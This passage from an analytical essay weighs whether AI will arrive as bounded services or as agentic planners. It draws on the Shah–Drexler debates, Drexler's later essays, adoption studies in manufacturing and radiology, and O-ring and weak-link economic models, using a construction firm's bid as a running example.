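Shah replied that a bounded task can involve broad understanding, as translation does. Ngo had guessed that Drexler would defend the overseer by saying it could also consist of bounded services, and Shah said he would make that argument himself. But Ngo had also pointed out that this defence leaves open how well a divided overseer would compete with an undivided one. Shah agreed that the crux was whether such tasks can be decomposed.

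In a separate discussion Shah gave an example of how to split a long task. A plan maker thinks for an hour and produces a plan, and a plan executor takes the plan and carries out its next step. Both are bounded. For the school bid, this would work if something called the plan maker again when the amendment arrived, and if the saved plan and its supporting files contained everything the plan maker needed, including the answer about weekends. Each new call would have to rebuild an understanding of the bid that a human manager simply carries around. If rebuilding takes a few seconds and loses nothing, Ngo's objection has little force here. If it takes most of the hour and misses things, he is right. (The pair also makes and carries out plans, so it might count as an agentic planner even if neither half does.)

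Although Shah defended a divided overseer, he disagreed with Drexler about competition. He expected that with enough data, computing power and model size, an opaque, tightly integrated system would outperform a transparent collection of services on any particular task. He based this largely on the record of end-to-end training, in which one system learns the whole route from input to output, and which had overtaken more structured methods in computer vision and language. Two years later he restated the view, saying that structured systems do the hardest tasks of the day until integrated systems gradually replace them, by which time people have found even harder tasks for structured systems to do.

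Shah conceded that he expected structured systems to generalise better to situations unlike their training. This matters for workflows because a late amendment to a one-off contract may well be such a situation.

Underlying this debate was a disagreement about why different skills might have few direct links. Drexler expected links between skills such as organic synthesis, traffic planning and ancient Greek to be sparse, and thought this was a feature of the tasks themselves. Shah suspected that the sparseness reflects the limits of human minds, though he said he didn't know how to argue for this further. Another participant suggested training one network to play Mario and another to translate Greek, connecting their internal layers, and seeing whether further training strengthens the connections. But the bid manager's difficulty is more in connecting a schedule with a penalty clause, where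 Drexler's case for sparseness is much weaker.

### Foundation models and Drexler's 2023 restatement

Drexler was suspicious of broad learning in a single system. He wrote that for AI systems generality was "a challenge, not a default", and thought it implausible that one system trained by trial and error could be the best way to provide both witty conversation and skilful driving. OpenAI published its first paper on the language model GPT-2 a month after his report, and language models soon had a good deal of generality by default.

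The resulting criticism of CAIS builds on the saving already described, from replacing many dedicated tools with one general learner. In a 2023 version, this saving could also make automation sudden. In its hypothetical example, building a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs $1 billion. Automating the first task therefore costs $1 trillion, but each later task costs only $1 billion, so automation could spread very quickly once the model exists. Few companies could afford to build the general model, so most AI services would be adapted from a handful of such models.

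This criticism leaves a place for specialised services, but for a different reason. A large general model costs more to run than a small specialised one, so developers have an incentive to adapt the general model to a job and then compress it. A translation service could probably be quite small, but a system that did a chief executive's job might need to be as general as possible. An orchestrator's job seems closer to a chief executive's than to translation.

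For the building firm, foundation models probably lower the cost of joining tools, because tools that share a base model can exchange information in ordinary English instead of incompatible file formats. But they also lower the cost P of using a planner, since the model behind the six tools may be able to run the whole bid. They also weaken Drexler's safety argument that diverse, independent services can compete with and check one another, because tools built on the same model may share its blind spots.

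Drexler reviewed his report section by section in 2023 and conceded several points. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but one general technology was now providing many of them. He wrote that language models "significantly (but not decisively)" undercut his argument that general agents would be more complex than services. He also thought that general agents might be more directly accessible than he had assumed, and that people would probably build them even though services had made them less valuable.

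His main defence was that general ability makes it easier to fill focused roles. Developers can use training, tuning and instructions to fit a general model to a bounded task, so AI can still take the form of services even if the underlying models are general. He still knew of no persuasive argument that powerful unitary agents would be more valuable or safer.

Drexler predicted that the most versatile services would interpret what people want and coordinate other models, evolving towards "functional equivalents of aligned, general agents". For a customer, this removes much of the contrast between services and agents, since the building firm would ask one system for a bid and receive one. The remaining difference would be in internal structure, which he expected to make the system easier to monitor, upgrade and control.

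### Orchestration in Drexler's later essays

Drexler has returned to the subject several times since 2024 in *AI Prospects*, a series of online essays. The most relevant essay, *Orchestrating Intelligence* (Drexler, 2025), begins with the cost of training, which grows roughly with the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) times the amount of training text. The best amount of text grows in proportion to the parameters, so the cost grows with the square of the model's size. For the price of one model with 500 billion parameters, a developer could train a hundred models with 50 billion each. Together they would have ten times as many parameters, and each would be much cheaper to run.

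The calculation covers only computing. By the same rule, each smaller model would use a tenth as much text as the large one, so a hundred of them would use ten times as much in total. They could share some of it, but sharing more would make them less specialised. The essay acknowledges that creating good specialists takes expert knowledge that AI companies mostly lack.

Drexler, the leading advocate of AI services, acknowledges in the essay that coordination costs have "undercut" the value of specialisation. He lists these costs as choosing which specialists to use, maintaining context across boundaries and managing workflows, which is close to a description of the bid manager's job. He answers that AI systems can now do this coordination themselves. He says large models will specialise in understanding context and directing the work, while smaller ones supply depth and speed.

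Drexler's evidence that this is already happening at scale is weak. It rests largely on a footnote that reproduces one AI model's summary of another model's research report, and he tells readers not to cite its details as facts. A stronger example is Biomni, a biomedical research system from Stanford in which a language model directs 150 specialised tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. But its developers describe it as a general-purpose AI agent, and Carlsmith might well class it as an agentic planner with a large toolbox. If the best examples of easy coordination are like this, they support Drexler's view of how capable systems will be structured internally, but they do little to show that firms don't need planners.

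*Beyond Monoliths* (2025) makes a similar case for specialists, comparing the use of one model for every task to a general practitioner performing brain surgery instead of calling a neurosurgeon. The comparison is apt, but the general practitioner is often the one who recognises that the patient needs a surgeon and makes the referral. The paper also assumes that no one model can perform optimally on every task, but a firm that wants an acceptable bid by the 14th may not need optimal performance on any of them.

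*The Bypass Principle* (Drexler, 2025) offers a different reply. It suggests that people overestimate obstacles to AI because they picture it fitting into existing jobs and processes. Software developers, for instance, now settle requirements through long rounds of consultation with users. AI systems could hold many of these conversations in parallel, checking the requirements for consistency and proposing options as they go. If the building firm had prepared its bid this way, the system might well have caught the promise about weekends, because it would have routinely compared new requirements with old ones. The relevant J would then be the cost of a workflow designed for AI from the start, which could be far below the cost of connecting six tools that the firm happened to buy.

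Drexler addresses revision most fully in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a retrospective on the essays. In its account, competing models propose plans and criticise each other's proposals, people choose among them with AI advice, specialised systems carry out bounded tasks within set budgets, and monitoring leads to revised plans. The plans include "plans for revising plans". In the school example, one service would flag the amendment, several would propose new schedules and prices, and another would check the draft for contradictions with anything the firm had told the client. The bid manager would choose among the proposals, which fits Drexler's long-standing view that people will want to keep strategic decisions for themselves.

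This at least makes somebody responsible for finding the weekend problem. Drexler thinks the whole scheme would work because human institutions already organise large projects in much this way, and the spacecraft they build reach the Moon. But those institutions also employ many managers, reviewers and schedulers to keep the specialists working together. For AI services to be a cheap alternative to a planner, they would need to do that work for a small fraction of what it costs when people do it.

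## The view that people and firms will do the joining

Firms already pay people to do that work, and proponents of the third position in the dispute expect this to continue. They think firms will buy AI tools, find that the tools fit badly into existing routines, and spend years rearranging those routines, while people keep deciding what happens next.

This position accepts that joining tools is expensive, which on its own would make a planner more attractive. But much of the expense comes only once. Suppose the building firm could gain £40,000 a year by automating its whole workflow. If it first spends £60,000 redesigning how it prepares bids, automation would gain it only a further £8,000 a year. A planner costing £10,000 a year would have been worth buying before the redesign, but afterwards it would cost more than it saves. The case for planners therefore depends heavily on whether firms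 reorganise before capable planners become cheap.

### Point solutions and system solutions

In their 2022 book *Power and Prediction*, the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb distinguish two ways of using a new technology. A point solution puts a machine into an existing workflow to do a task a person used to do. A system solution rebuilds the workflow around what the machine makes possible. In IET's *The AI revolution may take longer than you think*, Goldfarb warns that a firm can usually expect a point solution to deliver, at most, "what you've always done, but a little bit better".

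A tool that prices bricks more accurately is useful even if nothing else in the firm changes. But a tool that can reprice a whole school in a minute is worth much more if the firm also changes what it does with prices. The firm could price five possible schedules before deciding whether to bid, or show the client how much a September opening would add to the bill. Both changes would alter when the scheduler, the lawyer and the client get involved. In *Power and Prediction*, slides based on the book, Goldfarb (2022) expects AI's transformational gains to come from redesign on this scale.

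The book's historical model is the electrification of factories. *Power and Prediction; Disruptive Economics of AI*, a reader's notes on the book, explains that a steam-powered factory had one source of power, which turned a central shaft, and that belts and pulleys carried the motion to each machine. Many early buyers of electric motors replaced the steam engine and kept the shaft. That saved some money on power, but the machines still had to stand where the shaft could reach them. The larger gains came when owners gave machines their own motors and could arrange the machines in the order of the work. The economic historian Paul David found that electricity had little visible effect on productivity for about forty years after Edison's first central power station opened in 1882.

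A more recent model suggests why people might keep the coordinating role even when the tools are very good. In Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, a worker improves a piece of work in rounds. In each round the worker spots a possible improvement with probability γ, and the process ends when no improvement comes to mind. If each improvement is worth M after the cost of making it, the expected value of the whole process is

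V = γM / (1 − γ).

A better tool raises M. If M rises from £100 to £150, a worker with a γ of 0.5 gains £50, while a worker with a γ of 0.9 gains £450. The tool is worth most to people who are good at noticing what needs doing, such as a bid manager who remembers the promise about weekends. In this model, full automation requires somebody to specify the judgment in advance. As the tool improves, giving up a good person's judgment costs more, so full automation may become less likely.

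This is a good argument against replacing the bid manager with a fixed pipeline. It is weaker against a planner, which might notice the weekend problem by itself. In that case, γ would no longer belong only to the person. Agrawal and colleagues themselves describe generative AI as providing some aspects of judgment.

### The productivity J-curve

Redesigning a process takes effort that no customer pays for. Suppose ten people at the building firm prepare 100 bids a year. For one year, two work on the redesign, and the other eight prepare 80 bids. Measured productivity falls from 10 bids per person to 8. The next year, all ten use the new process and prepare 130 bids, or 13 each. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues called this pattern the productivity J-curve, because a graph of measured productivity dips before it climbs.

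In this example the dip is partly an accounting illusion. The firm spent the year building a better process, but the statistics don't include that process as output. Later they overstate productivity, because they don't include it as an input either. A real firm may also suffer actual losses, for example if the new tools disrupt work that used to go smoothly.

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found evidence of losses in manufacturing. One of its two datasets was a mandatory 2021 Census Bureau survey of factories, which asked about AI in scheduling, quality control, maintenance and other functions. The survey covered about 28,500 plants, of which 22.8% used any AI, according to *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The other dataset followed about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017, with growth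 figures up to 2021. All the data predate ChatGPT, so the AI was mostly prediction software and machine vision.

Well-run factories are more likely to adopt AI, which could make AI look better than it is. The study therefore estimated the early effect in three ways. Each figure below is the change in productivity associated with one standard deviation more AI use.

| Comparison | Change in productivity |
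|---|---|
| Plants with similar equipment, management, staff and other technology | −1.33% |
| The same firm in 2012 and 2017 | about −2% |
| Plants that adopted more AI because they didn't lack AI expertise | about −44% |

The last figure applies to marginal adopters, about 3% of the sample, which wouldn't have used much AI without that expertise. They also tended to have fewer digital records for the AI to learn from. The method assumes that AI expertise affects productivity only through the use of AI. The expertise raised AI use by only a little over 8%, so a small error in that assumption could produce a large error in the result. A loss of 1% or 2% is a more reasonable guide to the typical plant.

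The study also shows where the losses came from. Using the same method as for the 44% figure, it found that AI use led plants to hold more half-finished goods, buy more robots and cut staff. Plants at least 25 years old did worst, and roughly half of their loss came from giving up management routines that had worked. For instance, they were less likely to have shop-floor staff review performance figures or to make sure everyone knew the production targets. Those routines are a cheap way to coordinate a factory, so the older plants seem to have lost some of the joining that people were already doing.

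Later results were better. Firms that were using AI in 2017 and survived to 2021 had grown faster in sales, employment and output per worker. Greater AI use was associated with employment growth of 0.8% over those four years, while employment across the sector fell by 1.5%. But these figures leave out firms that failed, and the study couldn't identify when each firm adopted AI or when its gains overtook its losses. The dip is therefore better supported than the size of the recovery.

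Regulation doesn't explain the dip. Only about 1% of plant managers said that uncertainty about regulations or industry standards had held back their use of AI, while 43% named cost and 28% had trouble finding a use for it. Regulation has a much larger effect in hospitals.

### Radiology, with more than a thousand tools

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. Radiology looked easy to automate because the images are digital and researchers can check a system's answers. By September 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) list of authorised AI devices had 1,614 entries, about 76% of them in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026).

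Most of these tools are very narrow. A typical model looks for one finding in one type of image, such as lung nodules in a chest scan, as Mousa explains in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. A radiologist would need dozens of them to cover even a modest part of a day's work. Hospitals can buy platforms that run hundreds of models from different vendors, but somebody still has to combine the separate answers into a description of the patient. About 60% of the models are for stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for only a minority of the scans that American radiologists read.

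Each answer also needs checking. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection tools can slow radiologists down, because somebody has to work out which detections are false. Andrew Moriarity, the president of a Michigan radiology practice, calls himself an AI optimist but makes the same complaint in Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026), saying that he has to take more decisions every day because of AI. Tools that draft the radiologist's report seem to help more. One vendor, Rad AI, says they save about an hour in a nine-hour shift.

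Connecting even one tool can take more than a year. *Lessons learned from a multi-centre implementation of an artificial intelligence algorithm* (Vijjhalwar, Song and colleagues, 2025) followed five National Health Service (NHS) hospitals as they installed software that finds spinal fractures on existing CT scans. Each hospital needed a server, a secure internet connection, a rule that automatically forwarded the right scans from its image archive, and approval for how the software would handle patients' data.

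| Hospital | Months to data approval | Further months to first scan | Technical delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13 | 7 | Few; its own staff set up the server |
| B | 5 | 12 | Contractor waited for a £20,000 fee; duplicate scans |
| C | 11 | 9 | Contractor charged £15,000 and was slow to arrange meetings |
| D | 13 | Withdrew | Four months for a reply to the setup request |
| E | 6 | 13 | Six months for a reply; staff at first moved scans by hand |

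At hospital B, the forwarding rule sent more than a hundred copies of the same scan, which filled the workstation with repeat alerts. Engineers from the hospital, its contractor and the vendor spent twelve weeks on the problem without finding the cause. The vendor then wrote a patch that accepted only one scan per patient per day. The software could find fractures well throughout, so this was purely an integration cost.

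A larger NHS programme had similar trouble. It gave £21 million to 66 hospital trusts for AI that reads chest scans, and the organisers expected trusts to start using the tools from December 2023. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025) reports that 43 of the 66 trusts were using them by June 2025. Because trusts had different record systems, staff often had to repeat the integration at each one. One regional network avoided this because it had already standardised its systems, so earlier spending on common standards had lowered the cost of adding AI.

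These tools also cover only part of a radiologist's job. Mousa cites a 2012 study of staff radiologists at three hospitals, who spent 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest supervising scans, talking to other doctors, teaching and doing similar work. If AI had done all the interpreting instantly, the radiologists could have handled at most about 1.6 times as many cases (1/0.64), assuming the other work grew in proportion. In Gans and Goldfarb's O-ring model, people may also use the time they save to do their remaining tasks better. Interpretation probably takes up a much larger share of the time of radiologists who read scans remotely all day.

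Employment of radiologists has held up well. American training programmes offered a record 1,208 posts in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and radiologists' average pay that year was $571,000, according to *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 5% growth in radiology employment between 2024 and 2034, against 3% for all occupations. In November 2026 the data company MedScout found that a shortage of radiologists was leading hospitals to buy AI to add capacity instead of to replace radiologists, according to Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026).

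High employment could have causes other than the difficulty of joining the tools, though. Populations are ageing and doctors are ordering more scans. Faster reading can also increase demand, so radiologists could be busy partly because the technology works. After American hospitals replaced film with digital images, the number of scans per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008.

### Regulation, liability and payment

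Some of the obstacles in radiology have nothing to do with joining tools. Even if every hospital had the same image archive, most AI tools would still need a doctor to read the scan and sign the report. The FDA sets a much higher standard for tools that work without a doctor, which must reliably reject any scan they cannot handle. In the NHS chest programme, staff could look at the AI's reading only after finishing their own, so even a perfectly integrated tool could not have spared them that work. It could still move urgent scans to the front of the queue.

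Liability is a separate problem. Mousa reports that malpractice insurers often refuse to cover diagnoses that no doctor has reviewed, partly because one software fault could harm many patients. Vendors can sometimes solve this by taking on the risk. The maker of IDx-DR, software that screens for diabetic eye disease without a doctor, promises to pay for damage caused by the software's errors if the clinic has followed the rules for using it.

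Payment can lead people to adopt a tool whether or not it fits their work. Medicare began paying for computer-aided reading of mammograms in 2001, and American radiologists received an extra $7 for each mammogram read this way. By 2010 they were using the software for about 74% of mammograms. Yet a large study of clinics had found that those using it carried out 20% more biopsies and found no more cancer. MedScout concluded in 2026 that reimbursement determines which imaging tools become widely used. So how widely a tool is used is not a reliable measure of its integration cost.

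People in the field disagree about which obstacle matters most. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, says that AI could replace "a great deal of radiologists" now, and health leaders who share this view blame regulation for the delay. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* argues instead that the technology isn't ready. Mousa's evidence suggests that both sides are partly right. Rules and insurance hold back autonomous tools, but a model's performance can fall by as much as 20 percentage points at a hospital that didn't supply its training data. Each hospital therefore has reason to test a tool for itself, and testing is an integration cost that would remain even if the rules disappeared.

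### Slow diffusion and agents that integrate themselves

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the general case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of products, and the spread of those products through the economy. Methods can improve very quickly, but the spread depends on how fast people, organisations and laws change, and they expect it to take decades. Firms can't rely on trial and error where mistakes are dangerous. Much of the knowledge a firm relies on exists only in its employees' habits, so a developer can't collect it in advance. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of telling AI systems what to do and supervising them.

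In a September 2025 guide to the essay, they restated the argument so that it depends less on what AI can do. They wrote that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI systems, so AI cannot remove them just by improving its own design. If they are right, even a very capable planner would have to wait for the hospital's data committee.

The planner side replies that earlier technologies needed people to install them and reorganize work around them, as factories did with electric motors, whereas a capable agent might redesign the workflow it was joining. Patel made a version of this argument in the same December 2025 essay as his macrophage example, calling slow diffusion an excuse for missing capabilities. He argued that AI systems that were really like human workers would be easier to bring into a firm than a new employee, because they could read all its documents within minutes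 and share what they learned with every other copy. Firms hire people all the time without rebuilding their processes around them. On this view, integration costs are high because the tools are narrow, and would fall if the tools became more general.

At the five NHS hospitals, an agent could probably have drafted the forms, as many as nine at one hospital, and written the forwarding rules. It might also have found the cause of the duplicate scans. But much of the delay came from waiting for people, and an agent would have had to wait too, even if it did its own work instantly. Each hospital had one contact for data approval, often with nobody to cover holidays or sickness, and a contractor at hospital B wouldn't start without its £20,000. The study recorded elapsed months, not hours of work, so it can't show how much time an agent would have saved.

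New firms could avoid some of the waiting because they have no old routines to protect. This may be why younger factories did better with AI in the study by McElheran and colleagues. WKNO's *How AI is reshaping radiology* (2026) describes new "AI-native" radiology practices that claim to make radiologists more efficient. These practices still need licences and insurance, but a new construction firm could let an AI system prepare its bids with far less outside approval. Established builders would then have to change faster than they wanted or lose contracts. So slow diffusion in hospitals is rather weak evidence about industries where newcomers can start without anyone's permission.

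The planner side's reply could also weaken its own case, because an agent that can do integration work cheaply lowers J, the cost of joining narrow tools. The building firm could use a planner for two weeks to connect its six tools, then run the pipeline without it. The firm would still need a planner, but for much less work than running every bid, provided the bid manager could handle most surprises without it.

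## How much one unautomated step holds back the rest

Suppose the building firm's pipeline runs smoothly but whoever handles the surprises does it badly. One bad step out of seven can reduce a bid's value by more than a seventh, because the steps' contributions don't simply add up. If a well-written bid has the wrong price in it, the firm will either lose the contract or win it at a loss.

The standard economic model of such work comes from *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993). The title refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because its O-rings malfunctioned at the temperature on launch day.

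### Multiplying the steps

Kremer considers a product that takes n tasks. A worker's quality at a task, q, is the share of the product's maximum value that survives, on average, once the worker has done it. A q of 0.95 could mean a 5% chance of ruining the product completely, or a certain loss of 5% of its value. If mistakes at different tasks are independent, the first task leaves q₁ of the value, the second leaves q₂ of what remains, and so on. Expected output is therefore

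E(y) = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × nB

where k is the amount of capital, α is how strongly output responds to it, and B is output per worker, with one unit of capital, when nobody makes mistakes. The part in brackets is the one that matters here.

| Ten steps | Share of the value that survives |
|---|---|
| All at 0.99 | 0.90 |
| All at 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Nine at 0.99, one at 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Nine at 1.00, one at 0.50 | 0.50 |

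In the third row, perfecting the nine good steps would raise the result only from 0.46 to 0.50, while improving the bad step to 0.99 would raise the result to 0.90.

Fixing a bad step is also worth more when the other steps are better. If the other nine are at 0.90, raising the bad step from 0.50 to 0.99 adds 0.19 to the result. If they are at 0.99, the same improvement adds 0.45. The economist David Autor, quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), applies this to automation, arguing that when machines make some steps cheaper or more reliable, the remaining human steps become more valuable. So W, the extra value of automating the whole workflow, could grow as narrow tools improve, and better tools would not necessarily make planners less attractive.

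Kremer's model doesn't suit all work. It assumes that quantity can't replace quality, so two mediocre chefs can't stand in for one good chef. Garett Jones, in *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector*, argues that some jobs are "foolproof", meaning that two mediocre workers do as much as one excellent one. Sorting the tender documents into folders is probably one of these jobs.

The assumption that mistakes are independent may also be wrong. If the firm's tools share a base model and all misread the same sentence, their mistakes will tend to occur together. In the extreme case, if ten steps that are each 90% reliable always fail together, the whole process would succeed 90% of the time instead of 35%.

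Checking work between stages makes a bigger difference. Kremer describes production in stages, where workers can spot a defective item before anyone wastes more work on it. In Rembrandt's workshop, for example, one assistant prepared the canvas, another painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt painted the face and hands only if the result was acceptable. In this version of the model, the best workers do the last stages because a late mistake destroys more finished work.

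Mistakes in a bid are easier to fix than mistakes in a painting, because the firm can redo a step. If each of ten steps has a 0.90 chance of success and is followed by a perfect check, the firm will need about eleven attempts in total to produce a sound bid. A weak step then delays the bid without lowering its quality. O-ring production therefore best describes mistakes that nobody detects before the bid goes out, such as the promise about weekends.

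### Steps that are slow instead of bad

A step that a person does well can still hold back the rest because it takes time, as radiologists' duties away from the scans do. The limit on their caseload applies to any job. If AI frees a fraction f of working time and each unit of output needs as much of the other work as before, people can produce at most 1/(1 − f) times as much. Output can therefore at most double if half the time is freed and rise tenfold if 90% is freed, and making the AI any faster adds nothing.

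*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) reports a measured example from a motor factory. Soldering the cables took about 51% of the time in one stage of production. Having a robot do the soldering raised that stage's throughput by 81% to 99%. But soldering accounted for only 163 of the roughly 3,197 seconds of work each motor needed, so the estimated gain for the whole process was only about 5%, and even instant soldering would have raised that gain to at most 5.4%.

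The same arithmetic applies to office work. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI usually raises productivity by 20% to 60% in controlled studies and by 15% to 30% in most experiments in real workplaces. A firm would get a 15% to 30% gain by freeing 13% to 23% of working time. However, these studies cover particular tasks, and weak tools or inexperienced users could produce the same figures without any bottleneck.

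### How easily one step can replace another

The tenfold limit assumes that firms need the steps in fixed proportions. Economists measure how fixed the proportions are with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when the ratio of their prices changes by 1%. At σ = 0, the inputs are like left and right shoes, and more of one is useless without more of the other. At a very high σ, the inputs are nearly interchangeable. When σ is below 1, economists call the steps weak links.

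Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use weak links to estimate what AI could do for the whole economy. With equal weights on the steps, output in their model is

Y = (Y₁^ρ + Y₂^ρ + … + Yₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

If σ is below 1, then ρ is negative. A step with infinite output then adds zero to the sum, because infinity raised to a negative power is zero. If every step but one has infinite output, Y equals the output of the remaining step.

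The limit on the gain follows quickly. Let s be the share of all costs that goes on the steps AI will take over. In a competitive market, those steps also account for a share s of the sum in brackets. Making them infinitely productive removes that share and leaves 1 − s. Raising this to the power 1/ρ gives

new output / old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

| Share of costs with infinite productivity | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
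|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| One third (half of all labour) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Software accounts for about 2% of American output, so infinitely good software would make the country at most a few per cent richer. Jones and Tonetti use half of all labour as a rough proxy for work that people could do remotely at a computer. At their preferred σ of 0.3, they report an 18% gain from making all of that work infinitely productive, though their formula gives nearly 19%.

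Their evidence for 0.3 comes mainly from studies of how easily firms substitute machines for workers. One review of those studies found an average elasticity of 0.3, while newer estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these as upper limits, since a firm can replace workers by automating more tasks even if the tasks can't replace one another. That supports a σ below 1 but doesn't establish 0.3. The table shows how much the choice of σ matters.

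They also point to the share of national income that goes to the owners of computers. It rose to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though the amount of computing has grown enormously. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have risen. Charles Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), makes the same point by noting that a desk now holds about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive.

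The 18% figure depends heavily on the assumption that workers don't change jobs. If the office workers freed by AI moved into the remaining jobs, doubled the workforce there and did the work as well as the people already in it, output in the same model would rise by about 48%, with σ still at 0.3. Retraining an accountant as an electrician takes years, so the short-run gain should be closer to 18%.

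Within a single workflow like the building firm's, σ may be close to zero, because no number of excellent tender summaries will replace a missing price. An economy-wide σ shouldn't be applied to the firm, since it also reflects consumers' ability to buy fewer haircuts and more films.

### Weak links in the past and future

Jones and Tonetti estimate that if machines in American businesses had improved as they did since 1950 but had never taken over new tasks, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity would have disappeared. Total factor productivity is output relative to the combined amount of labour and capital. By this estimate, most of the gain came from giving machines more tasks rather than from improving them at tasks they already did.

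This result supports the value claim in the integration argument, since the equivalent today would be extending AI to the bid manager's work instead of perfecting the estimating tool. But it relies on an unusual measurement, in which Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one in different years. These estimates imply that machines' productivity at their tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's productivity at theirs. If the true rate of automation was only half as high, that minimum falls to 0.1 points and the historical argument becomes much weaker.

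Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future under two assumptions. In the first, AI continues the pattern of past automation. Growth rises from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would have been with steady growth. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. (An infinite income is a sign that the model is no longer a useful guide.) If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which they assume people get better at their work.

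Jones's slides for a May 2026 talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), raised the 2040 figure in the fast scenario to 13%. Bayesian Investor's reply to the paper, *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), expects far more, at 30% or higher. Bayesian Investor accepts the model but argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links no longer involve human labour. He expects this around the end of this decade, when general-purpose robots match a typical worker. Part of the evidence is the growing length of the tasks that AI can complete. Such trends are much better evidence about work at a computer than about wiring a house, so extending them to physical work needs separate support. Jones and Tonetti's slower scenario also extrapolates, from seventy years in which machines couldn't learn new tasks as AI systems can.

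Because of weak links, AI may cause harm sooner than it brings benefits. In a working paper with the same title as the slides, Jones notes that large gains require machines to do the vast majority of the weak links, but an attacker needs to break only one. An AI system that was superhuman only at software engineering could help someone hack the financial system. A planner could therefore be dangerous well before it could do most of the economy's work.

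### When automation makes the remaining work better

In the models so far, the unautomated step stays as good or as slow as it was. But a bid manager who no longer checks prices has more time to look for contradictions. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, build this into Kremer's model. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* sets out their equations for a worker with n tasks and a fixed number of hours, h. Output is the product of the task qualities:

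Q = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

If the worker spends hₛ hours on task s, its quality is a × hₛ, where a is the worker's productivity. The hours must add up to h. Since the tasks are alike, an even split is best, and it gives each task a quality of ah/n. The firm can also rent a machine that does a task at a fixed quality θ (theta) for a rent r per task. If it automates k tasks, the worker divides the same h hours among the other n − k, and output changes

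from (ah/n)^n to θ^k × (ah/(n − k))^(n − k).

Output therefore rises whenever

θ > (ah/n) × ((n − k)/n)^((n − k)/k).

The last factor is less than 1 as long as the worker keeps at least one task. So a machine can do its tasks worse than the worker did and still raise output, because the worker then does the remaining tasks better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism.

Suppose a manager has 12 hours for three tasks: pricing a job, writing the bid and making sure everything fits together. Each hour spent on a task adds one point to its quality score, which can exceed 1, and output is the product of the three scores. Four hours on each task gives an output of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. If the firm rents a pricing tool with a quality of only 2, the manager can spend six hours on each of the other tasks, and output rises to 2 × 6 × 6 = 72 even though the pricing is half as good. Renting a writing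 tool with a quality of 2 as well would lower output to 2 × 2 × 12 = 48.

Now suppose the available tools have a quality of 6 and rent for £1,700 each, and each point of output is worth £10.

| Tools rented | Quality of the three tasks | Output | Value minus rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 4, 4 | 64 | £640 |
| One | 6, 6, 6 | 216 | £460 |
| Two | 6, 6, 12 | 432 | £920 |
| Three | 6, 6, 6 | 216 | −£2,940 |

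Because each tool makes the other more valuable, renting two is worthwhile even though renting one is not, so the firm rents both or neither. If quality rises smoothly over the years from a low level, the firm rents nothing until quality reaches about 5.8 and then rents two tools at once. Gans and Goldfarb call this bundled adoption. Slow take-up of single tools is therefore poor evidence that AI has little to offer the workflow.

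*Workflows and Automation* reaches a similar result by a different argument. Doing one task often makes people better at related tasks. A bid manager who reads the whole tender is more likely to notice when a later amendment contradicts it, so the manager may keep reading tenders even after buying a tool that summarises them. Automating the first few tasks in a related group therefore adds little output, and automating the rest adds more.

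Under both results, a seller who can automate many steps together has an advantage. That seller could offer an agentic planner or a matched set of narrow tools. In the table, the firm does best with two narrow tools and a person.

The third tool fails because the standard has risen. At first a tool had to beat a manager who spent four hours on each task and reached a quality of 4, but by the end the manager spends twelve hours on a single task and reaches 12. If that task is making everything fit together, the narrow tools have tripled the quality of the human coordination that a planner would need to beat. This partly offsets the earlier point from Kremer's model that better tools make fixing the last step more valuable, since they do so only while that step is done badly.

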